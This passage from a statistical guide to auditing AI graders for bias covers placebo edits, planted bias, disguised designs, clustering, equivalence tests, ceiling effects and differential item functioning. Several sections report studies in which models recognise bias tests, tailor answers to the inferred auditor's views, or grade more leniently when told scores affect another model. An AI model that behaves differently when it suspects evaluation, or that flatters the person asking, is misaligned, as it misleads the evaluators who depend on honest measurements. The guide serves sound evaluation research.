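| Placebo pairs | Changes an irrelevant detail | The grader reacts this much to any edit |
| Planted bias | Lowers one side's scores by a known amount | The analysis is too weak to find a lean |
| Identical texts | Submits the same text twice | The gap is random variation or an effect of position |
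| Masked targets | Hides the names | Something other than the name causes the gap |

**Placebo pairs.** Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. A placebo edit, which reworded one sentence without changing its meaning, altered 14.1% of the answers, so the first result alone doesn't show gender bias. The placebo edit should be about as large as the real one, because larger edits can change more answers. In another of the team's tests, the share of changed answers to one question rose from 6% to 14% as the paraphrase grew from 5% to 60% of the text.

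Running the same prompt many times isn't a substitute for a placebo edit, such as a paraphrase. Of 24 combinations of edit, task and model, 14 showed effects larger than the model's run-to-run variation, but 12 of those 14 did not clearly exceed the effect of a paraphrase. However, some paraphrases change the meaning a little, which makes the placebo effect too large and real bias harder to detect. As an alternative, *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) makes 20 random word substitutions in each text, of the same length as the name swap.

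Counting changed verdicts also ignores their direction. Suppose a gender swap and a paraphrase each change 14% of verdicts, but the paraphrase's changes go equally in both directions while the swap's all favor men. The totals are the same even though the grader leans toward men. Yang and colleagues found an effect of this kind when Qwen3-32B classified biographies as describing professors or nurses. Swapping the gender changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did, but making a biography female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a logit. Testers should therefore compare the average signed difference in the real pairs with that in the placebo pairs.

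The right placebo depends on the comparison. For a named target, the tester can change the name of the invented town. For source labels, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, used labels that looked credible but carried no information. Graders reacted both to these and to labels naming the kind of system that wrote the text. Opposing positions need a larger placebo, such as two essays for the rent cap that the same writer produced from the same plan. The score gaps between such essays show how much scores differ when the position stays the same.

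**Planted bias.** A test may find no bias because it is too weak to detect it. The tester can copy the scores, lower those for one side by a known amount and check whether the analysis detects the change. If the grader gives whole numbers, taking one point off a random fifth of the right-leaning essays lowers their average by 0.2. The tester should try several sizes of bias, including the smallest that matters.

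This checks the analysis but not the grader. A grader that gives nearly every essay a 7 will show no lean, because it can't tell good essays from bad ones. So the tester should also plant differences in the texts, for example by deleting the best argument from some essays, and see whether the scores fall. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the small model Qwen2.5-7B graded 493 pairs in which one response was written to satisfy a criterion and the other to violate it. Its verdict changed in the right direction in only 37.7% of them, so finding no lean in such a grader would be very weak evidence that it is unbiased.

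**Identical texts.** Usami and colleagues gave two graders 102 pairs of exact copies under each of two prompts, and neither grader ever preferred one copy. But on pairs with a real difference, one of the graders, Qwen2.5-32B, picked the better response only 58.8% of the time under the stricter prompt, compared with 82.4% under the neutral one. A grader that calls every pair a tie passes the identical-text test, so the test should be run alongside pairs known to differ in quality. Blank texts should be a separate category, because Llama-3.1-8B declared a tie on all 40 pairs of ordinary identical texts but chose a winner in all 80 calls with blank ones.

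When the grader scores one essay at a time, the equivalent check is to grade the same essay twice. Meng, Karumbaiah and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Biases in Large Language Model Assessment of Linguistically Diverse Texts*, had GPT-4o grade 5,875 school essays twice before adding spelling errors or Spanish words. Essays in the lowest quarter on the first grading scored higher on average on the second, although the text was unchanged. This is regression to the mean. Some of those essays were in the lowest quarter only because their first score happened to be low. A tester who picks low-scoring essays, edits them and compares the new scores with the old ones will therefore see an improvement that the edit didn't cause. The remedy is to grade the originals again alongside the edited versions, several times each. Repeated grading matters because a single grading is weak evidence about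 a single essay. In Meng's data, the same kind of edit took one essay from 0.15 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1 and another from 0.45 to 0.

**Masked targets.** Suppose essays about Labour-run councils score 0.4 points higher than essays about Conservative-run ones, and still score 0.3 points higher when a neutral phrase replaces the party's name. The name accounts for about 0.1 points, and the rest comes from something else in the essays. Masking is also an edit that could change scores, so it needs a placebo, such as masking the name of the town.

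The mask has to cover the prompt as well as the response, as it did in *Poli-Bias*. Style can reveal an author even without a name, so Chae and colleagues had their ten models judge sets of rules for a story instead of prose. Different models had selected these sets from a common list, and with the labels hidden, the judges no longer favored their own selections. Masking is less useful for opposing positions, because hiding the position would also hide the argument.

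### A study that used most of these controls

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) set out to check a result from Lukk. When the models in Lukk's study rated aid requests one at a time from 1 to 5, they gave Black claimants 0.09 points more than White claimants. When the models ranked requests side by side, they put Asian claimants 0.067 places lower than White claimants. If a test's format can reverse a bias, that might explain why earlier studies of the same models disagreed.

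Vohra and Ravikiran put each of 12 résumés, 12 credit applications and 12 emergency medical cases under 40 names chosen to signal race and gender. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated each application from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected it, and ranked applications in groups of four, with ties allowed. The study took 40,726 requests.

None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, applications with Black names got ratings 0.047 points higher than the same applications with White names, about half of Lukk's figure, and the rankings showed no clear difference. With additional data, the researchers could rule out a ranking penalty against Black names as large as 0.067 places only in hiring. So the reversal did not appear, although a small penalty remains possible in lending and triage.

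The planted differences show how sensitive the rankings were. In triage, the analysis recovered a planted difference of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It recovered 0.10 as 0.08 and 0.05 as 0.03, but couldn't distinguish either from zero. The disputed effect was about as small as these last two, so the planted differences alone would not have justified the conclusion about hiring.

List position had a larger measured effect than race or gender. Being first on the list improved an application's rank by 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest difference between demographic groups was 0.049. The data can't establish that position really matters more, but if one group had usually come first, the study could have reported a bias larger than any it found.

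The study also nearly produced a false result about wording. When the researchers reworded the instructions for a subset of the résumés, applications with Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower than those with White names. This happened because the schedule that matched names to résumés had given the Black names weaker ones. Even under the original wording, the résumés paired with Black names averaged 2.96 and those paired with White names averaged 3.39. Once both groups had the same résumés, rewording changed the gap by only about 0.01. Counting how often each group appears with each base text in every subset would reveal this kind of mistake.

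These results come from five models and only 12 base texts in each area. Names are also a weak signal of race, so the models might react differently to an explicit statement of race.

### When the grader recognizes the test

In some of the groups of four, the applications were identical except for a name that signaled race, and the models tied the applicants every time. Vohra and Ravikiran also made groups in which the applicants differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood, and the models tied all of those too. The ties on race therefore don't by themselves show that the models were fair, or that they hid their preferences because they had noticed the test. When the researchers later asked the models what the request had been for, the models described 89% of each kind of group as a test of fairness or bias.

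Identical content and recognition always occurred together, so the study can't show which caused the ties. The instructions also allowed equal ranks for applications of equal priority, so a tie was the correct answer. Either way, a tie between identical texts provides almost no evidence of what the grader does when the texts differ.

This changes how to read one of Lukk's results. When requests differed only in a name that signaled race, the median model divided the money equally every time. When the requests also described different situations, it did so only 2% of the time. Lukk suggested that the models may have recognized a bias test, and pointed out that they rarely divided the money equally when requests differed only in the cause of need. But the cause of need, unlike a hobby, is a reason to give one person more. The ties over hobbies suggest that models treat requests equally whenever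 nothing relevant differs, whether or not they have a racial preference to hide.

A multiple-choice question can overstate how often graders recognize a test. When "a test of fairness" was among the listed answers, the models picked it for 70% of the groups that disguised a racial comparison and 74% of the disguised placebo groups, which contained no racial comparison. When they had to answer in their own words, the figures were 2% and 5%. An open question is therefore better, and the tester should ask it about placebo pairs too.

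### Disguised designs and their cost

A disguised design never puts matching texts next to each other. Suppose the tester has a pair of essays on rent caps and a pair on bus fares. One call compares the left-leaning essay on rent with the right-leaning essay on buses, and another compares the right-leaning essay on rent with the left-leaning essay on buses. If the grader gives any rent essay 1 point more than a bus essay and any left-leaning essay 0.2 points more than a right-leaning one, the left-leaning essay is 1.2 points ahead in the first call and 0.8 points behind in the second. Its average lead is 0.2 points, which is the grader's lean. With more groups, Latin squares separate the lean from other differences by placing each group equally often at each quality level and in each position on the list.

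The main drawback is lower precision, because differences between topics add noise. In Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring data, the smallest effect the study could reliably detect was 0.05 standard deviations for separate ratings and 0.22 for disguised rankings. Reducing the second figure to 0.07 required 600 more groups of applications, on top of the original 150, and a simpler statistical model.

Noise can also look like bias. Lukk found that the average gap between White claimants and other groups grew from $36 to $121 out of $10,000 when the comparison was disguised. This average used absolute gaps, so chance differences in opposite directions added up instead of canceling out. Even an unbiased model would show a larger average gap once it stopped dividing the money equally. Lukk's design had no disguised placebo to measure how much of the increase was noise.

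For graders that give scores, the simplest way to disguise a fairness test is to submit each essay in its own call. When Vohra and Ravikiran's models were given a single application and answered in their own words, none described it as a fairness test. But separate scores can be too coarse to show a small difference. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored responses separately from 0 to 100, and about 67% of pairs tied. The researchers then had it compare responses side by side, including 3,662 tied pairs in which one response was better by the study's reference standard. It chose a winner in 97.9% of these and was right in 78.5%. If most of a tester's pairs tie, disguised side-by-side comparisons may be worth the extra work.

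### Who the grader thinks is asking

A model may also adapt its answers to the person who appears to be running the test. Törnberg and Schimmel tested this in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, using 500 survey questions on which American Democrats and Republicans disagree strongly. With no information about who was asking, six models gave answers closer to the Democrats' on 70–77% of the questions. When the question began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", the share fell to 14–43%. When the asker was introduced as a progressive Democrat instead, it rose only to 85–93%.

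The researchers then asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear. With no information about that person, the models chose the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time, nearly as often as for a declared progressive (87%). Most also described the unknown person as a researcher, pollster or academic. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that models infer a left-leaning audience from an ordinary bias test, and that part of the measured lean is an attempt to please that audience. The models may also have taken "as a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one, which the researchers think probably explains some of the effect but not all.

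The models in this study were respondents giving their own views, not graders. A grader would behave the same way only if the grading prompt suggested something about the person asking, the grader inferred that this person wanted one side to score higher, and that inference changed the scores even though the rubric covers only strength of argument. A rubric and a single essay probably reveal less about the person asking than a political survey question does.

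Graders do react to other context in the prompt. When Gupta and colleagues told three graders how their scores would affect the graded model's future, the graders mostly became more lenient. In one case, the share of subtly harmful responses flagged fell from 33% to 23%. This change in severity doesn't show that a grader would favor one political side.

A tester can check whether the grader adapts to the person asking by grading every pair three times: with the normal prompt, with one from a conservative and with one from a progressive. If the essays for rent caps lead by 0.3 points with the normal and progressive prompts but trail by 0.1 with the conservative one, the grader is adapting, and the 0.3-point lead applies only to prompts that suggest a similar person. The main result should therefore come from the exact prompt that the grader receives in use.

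## Analysing score differences within pairs

Suppose a tester has frozen 400 pairs of essays, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning version, and a grader has marked every essay pass or fail in its own call. The verdicts look like this:

| | Right-leaning essay passes | Right-leaning essay fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Left-leaning essay passes** | 290 | 34 |
| **Left-leaning essay fails** | 14 | 62 |

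The left-leaning essays pass 324 times (81%) and the right-leaning ones 304 times (76%), a gap of 5 percentage points. Both essays get the same verdict in 352 of the 400 pairs, so the whole gap comes from the other 48. Only the left-leaning essay passes in 34 of these and only the right-leaning one in 14, which gives (34 − 14) / 400 = 0.05.

### The McNemar test

If the grader has no lean and the essays are well matched, a split pair is equally likely to favor either side. About 24 of the 48 split pairs should then favor the left. The McNemar test measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

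χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (34 − 14)² / (34 + 14) = 8.33,

where b and c are the numbers of pairs that split each way. Without a lean, the statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time and 8.33 only about 0.4% of the time. The approximation is poor when fewer than about 25 pairs split, and the tester should then work out the exact coin-flip probability instead.

The standard error of the gap also depends mostly on the split pairs:

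SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(48 − 1) / 400 = 0.0171.

The 95% interval is therefore 5 ± 1.96 × 1.71, or about 1.6 to 8.4 points.

Comparing 81% with 76% as if they came from two unrelated sets of 400 essays would give a standard error of 2.9 points and an interval from −0.7 to 10.7. Pairing gives a narrower interval because whatever makes an essay easy or hard to pass, such as its topic and writer, mostly affects both versions and cancels out.

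For numerical scores, the tester subtracts one score from the other in each pair, averages the differences, and divides the standard deviation of the differences by √n to get the standard error of that average. If the grader picks the better of two essays, the tester can count a win only when the same essay wins in both presentation orders, and use the two sides' win counts as b and c.

### Pairs on the same topic

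This calculation treats each pair as separate evidence, but test sets usually contain many pairs on each topic. Suppose the 400 pairs cover 40 topics with ten pairs each, and the gaps in two pairs on the same topic have a correlation of 0.2. The design effect, the factor by which this clustering increases the variance of the average, is

1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8,

where m is the number of pairs per topic and ρ is the correlation. The 400 pairs are then worth only about 143 independent ones. The standard error grows by √2.8, from 1.71 to 2.87 points, and the interval widens to about −0.6 to 10.6. It now includes zero, so the finding of a general lean to the left no longer stands.

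The tester can get the standard error right without knowing the correlation by averaging the gap within each topic and treating the 40 averages as the data. In this example, the averages would have a standard deviation of about 18.1 points, and dividing that by √40 again gives a standard error of about 2.87.

Even a correlation of 0.2 implies that the grader's lean varies a lot from topic to topic, with a standard deviation of about 15 points around the average of 5. If the leans follow a normal curve, the grader favors the right on more than a third of topics.

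The wider interval is the right one for a claim about political topics in general, which treats these 40 as a sample. If the hypothesis covers only a fixed list, like the earlier one about 20 economic issues, the differences between topics are not sampling error, and the interval for these 40 topics is about 2 to 8 points. The tester could then report that the grader favored the left on the listed topics, but couldn't predict that it would do so on a new list.

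For general claims, new topics improve precision more than new pairs on old topics do. Doubling the set to 20 pairs on each of the 40 topics would only narrow the interval from ±5.6 points to ±5.2. Adding 40 new topics with ten pairs each would use the same number of essays and narrow it to ±4.0.

### Repeated runs are not extra pairs

It costs little to run a grader on the same pair a hundred times, and it is tempting to count the results as a hundred pairs. But repeated runs only show more precisely how the grader treats that one pair. With n independent pairs and r runs of each, the variance of the average gap is

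(σ²_pair + σ²_run / r) / n,

where σ_pair is how much the grader's typical gap differs from pair to pair and σ_run is how much the gap changes between runs of the same pair. More runs shrink only the second term. If both standard deviations are 1 point, 100 pairs graded once give a standard error of 0.14. Ten runs each reduce it to 0.105, and a hundred runs each to 0.1005. Grading 200 pairs once gives 0.10, with a fiftieth of the calls.

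*Same Text, Different Filename* shows how much this can matter. In its first study, three models graded the writing in four documents 152 times under each of six filenames. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored documents labeled as Claude's an average of 0.099 points lower than the same documents labeled as a rival's, with a 95% interval from −0.137 to −0.060. But the difference was −0.09, −0.56 and −0.49 on three of the documents and +0.75 on the fourth. An interval that treats the four documents as the data runs from about −1.06 to +0.86. The study therefore gives a very precise estimate for these four documents but almost no information about how Claude would score others. The follow-up study was better designed for generalizing to new documents, with 90 texts written from 30 briefs, only 12 gradings of each text under each label, and the brief as the unit of analysis.

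Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) faced the same choice in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, which tested whether graders lower a score when the prompt mentions a low score from an earlier attempt. Eight models graded 20 fixed texts on a scale from 0 to 5, a hundred times at each of four temperatures. The researchers calculated intervals by resampling the 20 tasks instead of the individual calls. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was called 8,000 times in each condition, but the interval for its average drop of 0.71 points still ran from 0.25 to 1.14 because the drop varied so much between tasks.

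Repeated runs also leave the wording of the grading prompt fixed. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that anyone who uses a grader commits to one wording, and the scores are subject to whatever variation that choice introduces. To measure this variation, a tester has to paraphrase the instructions, and even three paraphrases give only a rough estimate.

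Adding graders doesn't necessarily help either. In an example from *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), a researcher averages the writing scores of six models from six providers and finds a difference between two conditions. The human scores behind the example show no significant difference (p = 0.47). The panel had mainly scored one essay topic 0.15 points too high and another 0.06 points too low. This bias differed between the conditions, so it didn't cancel out. More data can't remove such a bias, as Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) argue in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*.

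### How many pairs to write

For pass/fail verdicts, the number of independent pairs needed is

n = [z₁√p + z₂√(p − δ²)]² / δ²,

where p is the share of pairs that split and δ is the gap the test should be able to detect. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. In the example 12% of pairs split, so a 5-point gap requires

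n = [1.96 × √0.12 + 0.84 × √0.1175]² / 0.05² ≈ 374.

The 400 pairs would have been enough if they had been independent. With ten pairs per topic and a correlation of 0.2, the tester needs 2.8 times as many pairs as independent sampling would require, or about 1,050 pairs on 105 topics. Writing more pairs on the original 40 topics could never raise power to 80%, because at this correlation the test needs at least 75 topics, however many pairs each one has.

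Detecting a 2.5-point gap instead of a 5-point gap takes roughly four times as many independent pairs, about 1,500. If 24% of pairs split instead of 12%, the number needed to detect a 5-point gap roughly doubles, to about 750. Some pairs split only because the grader is inconsistent, and taking the majority verdict over several runs removes many of these splits.

For numerical scores the formula is simpler: n = 7.85 σ²/δ², where σ is the standard deviation of the gaps. Detecting the 0.2-point lean in the rent-cap hypothesis takes about 196 independent pairs if σ is 1 point and about 442 if it is 1.5. The tester can estimate σ from a small pilot, preferably with the same grader. *Same Text, Different Filename* used a free model from another developer for its pilot, and that model's scores were far noisier than those of the three graders in the main study.

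### Leans that cancel out

If a grader favours one side on some topics and the opposite side on others, the score gaps can cancel out in the signed average. The average absolute gap ignores direction, so it still counts them.

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) compared AI graders with human ratings of sentiment and toxicity and reported both kinds of average. Two older programs for rating sentiment had larger errors than the AI graders on individual sentences, but smaller signed errors on average, because their positive and negative errors canceled out more completely.

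Random noise inflates the average absolute gap, as it did in Lukk's disguised comparisons. If a grader has no lean and its gaps vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the average absolute gap will be about 0.4. The tester therefore has to compare the observed average with the average absolute gap in placebo pairs or between repeated gradings. Søfteland, Kvernebo and Bhatti-Søfteland (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Identity-cued scoring asymmetry in LLM verification of realist CMO extraction*. They studied an AI grader that checked information extracted by five AI systems, and measured how much its scores varied on repeated scoring. The asymmetry in scores was robustly larger than this variation for three of the systems, but they couldn't distinguish it from noise for the other two, Claude and Codex.

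For most purposes, a better summary is the signed average together with the spread of the true leans across topics. *Same Text, Different Filename* did a similar calculation for its labels, splitting each grader's reaction to them into a part that was the same on every document and a part that differed between documents. The constant part made up 57% of the total for GPT-6.1 Sol and 62% for Gemini 4 Argon, but only 19% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Four documents are too few for reliable percentages, but a single average clearly describes Claude's behavior badly. If most of a grader's lean depends on the topic, its developer can't correct it by adding a constant to one side's scores.

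### Testing many topics or groups

Leans can differ by topic, but the 400-pair example has too few pairs per topic to show which topics have one. With ten pairs per topic and 12% of pairs splitting, a typical topic has one split pair, while the exact test needs at least six, all in the same direction, to reach the 5% level. A tester who wants results for each topic needs far more pairs per topic, or numerical scores.

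Each extra test raises the chance of a false alarm, so the tester needs to correct for the number of tests. Suppose five topics have p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.020, 0.035 and 0.30. Holm's method compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3 and so on, and stops at the first failure. The first two pass (0.004 is below 0.010 and 0.012 is below 0.0125), but 0.020 is above 0.0167, so Holm's method flags two topics. The Benjamini–Hochberg method compares the same values with 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, finds the largest p-value below its threshold, and flags that topic and all those with smaller p-values. Here that p-value is 0.035, so it flags four topics.

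Holm's method keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, which suits a few main hypotheses. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged topics below 5%, which suits a search for topics to retest with new pairs.

No correction helps if the individual tests test the wrong hypothesis. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, studied audits that look for combinations of identities, such as Muslim women, that a model treats differently from what the separate effects of each identity would predict. They built 150 artificial datasets in which the separate effects simply added up, so no combination should have been flagged. A common method still flagged an average of 66 of 738 combinations, because it tested whether identity mattered at all. A method that compared each combination with the sum of the separate effects flagged an average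 of 0.09. Someone testing graders can make a similar mistake. If a grader favors the left by 5 points on every topic, the measured lean will differ significantly from zero on some topics and not on others, although the true lean is the same on all of them. To show that the grader leans differently on rent caps, the tester has to compare the lean on rent caps with the lean on the other topics.

### Showing that any lean is small

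With enough data, even a trivial lean becomes statistically significant. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested 240 combinations of model, prompt and rating scale, and 67% differed significantly from the human ratings, but only 7% differed by more than 0.3 points on the scale from 1 to 7. A non-significant result is not evidence of fairness either. With clustering taken into account, the lean in the 400-pair example is not significant, but its interval still includes a lean of 10 points.

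An equivalence test avoids both mistakes. The tester uses the smallest lean that matters, already stated in the hypothesis, as the margin and runs two one-sided tests, one for a lean to the left at least as large as the margin and one for a lean to the right of at least that size. If the tester can reject both leans at the 5% level, they can report that there is no lean larger than the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies within the margin. Using the 95% interval, as in the earlier rule about ±0.2 points, is slightly stricter.

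Suppose a second grader marks the same 400 pairs, with 20 splits in favor of the left and 18 in favor of the right. The gap is 0.5 points, and if the pairs are independent, the 90% interval is −2.0 to 3.0. This is within a margin of 4 points in either direction, so the grader passes. If its gaps have the same topic correlation of 0.2, the interval becomes −3.7 to 4.7 and the grader no longer passes, even though the gap is still 0.5 points. Clustering widens the interval, which makes it harder to show either fairness or bias.

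Vohra and Ravikiran declared their margins beforehand, at 0.090 rating points and 0.067 rank positions. Smaller margins require more pairs. If the true lean is zero and 10% of pairs split, an 80% chance of passing requires about 535 independent pairs with a margin of 4 percentage points and about 2,140 with a margin of 2.

### Ceilings and floors

Testers sometimes need to compare two differences, for example to find out whether a party label lowers the scores of right-leaning essays more than those of left-leaning ones. The usual method, difference-in-differences, subtracts one drop from the other. *CompanionBench* (2026), a benchmark of emotional support from AI models, used it to test whether GPT-5.1, as a grader, favored OpenAI's models. For each conversation, the researchers subtracted the other graders' average score from GPT-5.1's. They then compared this difference for OpenAI's models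 with the difference for models unrelated to any grader. With GPT-5.1's own conversations excluded, OpenAI's models still had an advantage of 0.17 points in English and 0.26 in Chinese.

The calculation assumes that a one-point loss looks the same everywhere on the scale. At the top of a scale it doesn't. Take two essays on a scale that stops at 5, and a label that makes the grader think one point less of each:

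| | Essay A | Essay B |
|---|---|---|
| Quality as the grader sees it, without the label | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Score without the label | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Quality as the grader sees it, with the label | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Score with the label | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Observed loss | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Essay B deserves 5.5 but the scale stops at 5, so half of its loss doesn't show in its score. The label seems to lower essay A's score twice as much, although it affects both essays equally. If the A essays are mostly right-leaning and the B essays mostly left-leaning, the tester will report a political lean that comes from the scale's upper limit. With a thousand such pairs, this false result would be highly statistically significant.

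A ceiling can also hide a real directional bias. If two equally good essays both deserve more than the maximum score of 5, and the grader takes 0.3 points off one of them, both may still score 5.

An average below the maximum doesn't rule the problem out. Suppose the quality of a set of essays has a mean of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5. About a third of the essays are above the maximum score of 5, but the average score is 4.7. A label that takes half a point off every essay will lower this average by only 0.40, compared with 0.50 in a set with a mean of 4.0. The tester should therefore check the share of scores at the maximum as well as the average.

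A grader can also create its own floor by avoiding the lowest scores. *CoMPASS* (2026) measures how far language models encourage users to treat them as companions, and compares each model's scores in test and control conversations. One of its two graders gave the controls an average of 0.29. The other rarely gave a zero and averaged 1.21, which left much less room for the test conversations to score higher. The two graders ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98, but test conversations scored lower than controls in only 1 of 24 comparisons under the first grader and in 8 under the second. The Claude models had the lowest control scores under the first grader, and their effects reversed under the second.

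Many graders use only part of the scale. In the first study of *Same Text, Different Filename*, all 10,944 scores lay between 2.5 and 6.8 out of 10. Although the scale allowed one decimal place, three values made up 76% of Claude's scores. With such coarse scores, an average difference of 0.2 points may mean that one essay in five drops by a whole point while the rest stay the same.

Rounding can produce false differences in the middle of the scale too. If a label takes 0.2 points off essays that deserve 6.4 and 6.6, and the grader gives whole numbers, the first essay scores 6 with or without the label and the second falls from 7 to 6. These errors average out if the essays are spread evenly between whole numbers, but not if one side's essays cluster near a rounding point. Rahul and colleagues designed their method to raise a false alarm in at most 5% of datasets, but in their simulations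 it did so in 20% when they rounded the answers to a questionnaire scale.

Pass rates are limited to between 0% and 100%, so which side a label hurts more can depend on the unit. Suppose a label lowers one side's pass rate from 95% to 90% and the other's from 50% to 40%. The second side loses twice as much in percentage points, but the first loses more in log-odds (0.75 against 0.41). Both units are valid, so a claim that a label hurts one side more should name the unit, and it is much stronger if it holds in both. *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) made this kind of check on two gains in accuracy, from 17% to 62% on easy test items and from 57% to 66% on real data. The first gain was larger in percentage points, in log-odds and as a share of the remaining errors.

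### Remedies for a bounded scale

The best remedy is to choose responses of middling quality before the test. *Same Text, Different Filename* used texts that its author considered "not very good" for this reason. A pair that scores 5 out of 5 in both versions contains very little information about directional bias, and no statistical model can recover the missing information. Asking for scores out of 100 reduces rounding errors, unless the grader still gives most good essays a 95.

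If many scores are at a limit, the tester can fit a censored model. The best known is the Tobit model, which assumes an underlying score with no limits and treats a 5 on a 5-point scale as "5 or more". *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of how personalized AI stories change people's attitudes to policy risks, compared the Tobit model with ordinary regression. On every question in its second experiment, the stories raised the share of people who gave the highest answer by 7 to 11 percentage points. The Tobit model estimated larger effects than ordinary regression, as expected when a ceiling hides part of an increase. The correction assumes that the underlying scores follow a normal curve, so it is least reliable when most scores are at the limit.

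Ordinal models don't assume that the steps between scores are equal. Yamauchi (2020), in *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes*, argues that the difference between two ordinal answers isn't well defined, because a step from 4 to 5 may not mean the same as a step from 7 to 8. An ordinal model estimates a series of cutpoints on an underlying scale and how far a label moves a response along that scale. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) used one for AI graders' scores from 1 to 10. In that model, a change in the test conditions multiplies the odds of scoring above a given level by the same factor at every level. For matched pairs, the model also needs a term for each pair or topic, and it can be extended to several graders at once.

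Even without such a model, the tester can check whether a result depends on the ceiling. Kapetanovic and colleagues did this because many texts scored close to 5 without the earlier score in the prompt. Scores at the maximum can only move down, so a ceiling might have made random changes look like a systematic drop. They first compared the size of the drop with the distance from the ceiling in all 160 combinations of model and task. The drops were somewhat larger near the top in the raw data, but after adjustment for model and type of task, the relationship was too uncertain to interpret. They then kept only the 60 combinations with an average score between 3.0 and 4.5 in the original condition. The score still fell in 50 of them, by an average of 0.23 points, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.34, so the ceiling can't be the whole explanation.

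A tester can repeat this check on any set of pairs by recalculating the lean without the essays near the limits. The scores used to choose the essays should come from separate runs or from human raters, because choosing them by a single noisy score would bring back regression to the mean. Kapetanovic and colleagues largely avoided this by using averages of up to 400 calls to choose essays.

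## Testing unpaired responses for differential item functioning

Most responses a grader scores in real use have no matched partner. A developer might have 600 political essays that users asked a model to write, 300 left-leaning and 300 right-leaning, and an AI grader's marks for each on the same ten criteria. The essays differ in topic, length and skill, so the developer can't subtract one score from another as in a matched pair. But the developer can group essays that are about equally good and check for each criterion whether the grader passes one side's essays more often.

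### Comparing essays within quality bands

The tester first needs a matching score, a measure of each essay's overall quality. It could be the total rubric score, the total without the criterion under study (the rest score), or a human rating. The example here uses human ratings because a total from the grader may itself contain the bias being tested for.

The tester then sorts the essays into bands by matching score and compares the two sides within each band. Psychometricians call the group they are worried about the focal group and the other one the reference group. Here the focal group is the right-leaning essays, and the criterion is "answers the strongest objection":

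| Quality band | Left-leaning essays that pass | Right-leaning essays that pass | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30 of 100 | 20 of 100 | −10 points |
| Middling | 62 of 100 | 50 of 100 | −12 points |
| Strong | 87 of 100 | 80 of 100 | −7 points |

Each band has 100 essays per side, so the overall pass rates of 60% and 50% already show the gap. A less balanced collection could hide it. If the right-leaning essays were 50 weak, 100 middling and 150 strong, and the pass rates within each band stayed the same, 60% of them would pass overall, the same as on the left.

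### The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio

The Mantel-Haenszel procedure combines the bands into one odds ratio, where the odds are passes divided by fails. In the weak band the odds of passing are 30/70 on the left and 20/80 on the right, so the left's odds are 1.71 times the right's. The ratio is 1.63 in the middling band and 1.67 in the strong one. The gaps in percentage points range from 7 to 12, but the odds ratios are almost the same, so a single odds ratio describes all three bands well.

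The formula for the common odds ratio is

α = Σ(A × D / T) / Σ(B × C / T),

where A and B are the left-leaning passes and fails in a band, C and D are the right-leaning passes and fails, and T is the number of essays in the band. With T = 200 in every band,

α = (2,400 + 3,100 + 1,740) / (1,400 + 1,900 + 1,040) = 7,240 / 4,340 = 1.67.

ETS converts this into its delta scale, on which zero means no difference and a negative value means that the criterion is harder for the focal group:

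Δ = −2.35 × ln α = −2.35 × 0.512 = −1.20.

To test for significance, the tester works out how many left-leaning essays would pass if the side made no difference within a band. Each side would then have half of the passes in each band, or 25, 56 and 83.5, for a total of 164.5. The actual total is 179. The variance of this total is 28.7, so the test statistic is

χ² = (|179 − 164.5| − 0.5)² / 28.7 = 6.8.

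Without a lean, a value this large would occur only about 0.9% of the time.

The standardization method, which Dorans and Holland describe alongside Mantel-Haenszel, gives the result in a more familiar unit. It averages the gaps across the bands, weighting each by its number of focal essays:

(100 × −0.10 + 100 × −0.12 + 100 × −0.07) / 300 = −0.097.

A right-leaning essay is therefore about 10 percentage points less likely to pass than a left-leaning essay of the same quality. This figure is easier to explain than a delta value, but it depends more on the mix of essays. If most of the essays had been strong, the gap would have been closer to 7 percentage points.

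### Categories A, B and C

ETS sorts results by size as well as significance. A difference of less than 1 delta unit in either direction is negligible (category A), one from 1 to 1.5 is moderate (B), and one of 1.5 or more is large (C). These limits correspond to odds ratios of about 1.53 and 1.89 (Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková, 2026, *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning*). If half of the reference group passes, about 40% of an equally good focal group passes at the first limit and 35% at the second.

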